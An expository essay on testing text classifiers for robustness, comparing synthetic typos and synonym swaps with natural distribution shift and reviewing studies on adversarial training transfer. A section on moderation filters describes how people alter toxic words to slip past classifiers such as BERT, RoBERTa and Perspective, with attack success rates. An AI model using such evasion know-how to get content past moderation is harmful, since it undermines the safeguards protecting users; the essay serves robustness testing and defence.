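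Artificial tests can still predict natural performance. Taori and colleagues had averaged many corruptions, and some were more predictive than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that a careful selection of corruptions predicts robustness to natural ones much better than the standard sets do. It also cites evidence that models that cope with artificial blur tend to cope with real blur. A test is most likely to be informative when the artificial change imitates the natural one.

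There is less evidence for language. In their 2021 survey of robustness, Wang and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to connect the two kinds of shift systematically. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) also distinguishes them, and notes that adversarial and perturbed test sets are meant to challenge models, not to represent natural language.

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of robustness in three LLMs. Their adversarial tests were PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++. For natural shift, they used 300 product reviews from an Indian online shop and 100 medical cases, which they assumed differed from the models' training data. The two kinds of robustness had no clear relationship in Llama 2 7B, a negative one in Llama 2 13B and a positive one in Mixtral.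 Each correlation came from comparing the model's scores without a defence and with two defences, so it was based on very few data points. All three models are also old. The study gives no good reason to expect robustness to carry over from adversarial tests to natural shift, but it is too small to rule it out.

A larger experiment by Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether success on one unfamiliar test set predicts success on another. They fine-tuned seven models on one collection of sentence pairs and repeatedly tested them on seven others during training. Some of these, such as HANS and ANLI, were deliberately difficult. Like Taori and colleagues, they first removed the part of each score that ordinary accuracy could predict. For test set d at training step t, the remainder is

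$$e^{d}_{t}=s^{d}_{t}-\hat{s}^{\,d}_{t}$$

where s is the actual accuracy and ŝ is the accuracy predicted from the model's score on the familiar collection. They then calculated the correlation between the remainders for each pair of test sets.

Results on different test sets did not correlate in any general pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. OPT 30B, fine-tuned on SNLI, got 86.0% right on one unfamiliar test set and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. None of these test sets consists of mistyped text, so the experiment does not show whether typo tests are predictive. It does suggest that testers should be wary of treating success on one difficult test as evidence of general robustness.

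### Training on one kind of change

Robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over easily to others. Belinkov and Bisk found that training translation models on easily generated artificial changes gave them little protection against human misspellings. In reWordBench, however, training reward models on paraphrases did help them with some other changes.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested the idea on DistilBERT classifiers in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They trained some on texts from DeepWordBug, which alters characters in influential words ("pKorly" for "poorly"), and others on texts from TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. They then attacked the classifiers with PWWS, which also replaces words with synonyms. The table gives accuracy under that attack.

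| Texts | Ordinary training | Trained on altered characters | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on altered characters helped, but much less than training on synonyms. It still helped less with four times as many altered texts. In the classifier's internal representations, DeepWordBug's texts were bunched together, while TextFooler's were more spread out. DeepWordBug's texts may have missed many areas where the classifier was vulnerable, which could explain why training on them helped less.

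The paper calls character changes unrealistic and synonym replacements realistic. For ordinary users, these labels are almost backwards, since people often make typos but don't accidentally write "motorbike" for "ride". The experiment is better evidence that protection against one kind of change transfers only partly to another. In a separate test on network traffic, training on unrealistic examples protected the model completely, so how much protection transfers depends on the problem.

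### Filters that people try to evade

The frequency argument holds only if people don't choose their words to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, but spammers and people who post abuse do. If they find a kind of message that gets past the filter, they can send it repeatedly, so a slice that was rare last month may be common this month.

Suppose one in 200 altered versions of a blocked message gets through a filter. A user who makes a random typo will almost never produce one, but someone who tries 200 versions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and someone who tries 500 has a 92% chance. Worst-case tests are therefore a reasonable measure of a filter's risk from people who try repeatedly, even though they exaggerate the danger of ordinary typos. They can still exaggerate that risk if the search uses information that outsiders don't have, such as the filter's exact scores,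 or makes more attempts than the service would allow.

The alterations a program invents may also differ from those people use. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online and built a search program, ANTHRO, that draws on them. Its attacks succeeded against BERT about 83% of the time and against RoBERTa about 91%. Human judges rated ANTHRO's texts 50% better at keeping the meaning and 40% better at passing for human writing than those of TextBugger, which relies on invented rules.

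These success rates still come from a program that searches for alterations that work, so they don't measure how often real evaders succeed. Ye and Le (2023) came closer with *NoisyHate*, a fixed test set built from toxic words that social media users had altered. They argue that programs don't capture all the traits of such alterations. The human alterations still misled BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity.

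Testers of abuse filters also have to check that a message is still abusive after the change. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) report in *TaeBench* that programs that alter toxic text often produce invalid or ambiguous messages, which are less useful for testing real moderation systems. They therefore used models and human reviewers to keep only texts that were still toxic, grammatically reasonable and natural. The remaining texts also misled other toxicity detectors.

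The best evidence about a filter in use comes from regularly sampling the messages it lets through and having people label them. A search before release can find weaknesses, but it can't show which ones evaders will discover or what they will try after a repair.

### Errors that rewording cannot reveal

All of these tests start from existing texts, so testers learn little from them about how a classifier handles new topics. Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort complaints and then launches a new product. Adding typos to last year's complaints won't produce any about that product. The classifier may be stable on the old complaints and still send every complaint about the new product to the wrong department.

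A model may also lack the knowledge to classify a text, however it is worded. For example, a reviewer might praise a film by comparing it to a classic that the model has never encountered. If the model mistakes the comparison for criticism, it will probably do the same when the sentence contains a typo or a synonym. A test without labels will miss this error because the model's answer stays the same.

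The same happens when a misleading word remains after the rewording. A classifier that associates "pleasure" with praise may label both "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" as positive. A tester with correct labels would notice these mistakes on the original texts, but the perturbations would add nothing.

Labels can be wrong too. If a tester makes ten versions of a mislabelled film review, the wrong label carries over to all of them, and a classifier that answers correctly each time appears to make ten mistakes. If many reviews of one kind are mislabelled, they can even look like an error slice. Wrong labels can also hide a classifier's errors, which is harder to notice. If the people who labelled both the training and the test data misread sarcasm as praise, the classifier will learn their mistake, and its wrong answers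 will match the test labels and count as correct.

To look for these errors, the tester needs new texts and independent labels. A random sample of recent messages will include new topics in proportion to how often they occur. People who have not seen the classifier's answers should label the sample, preferably with help from someone who knows the subject.
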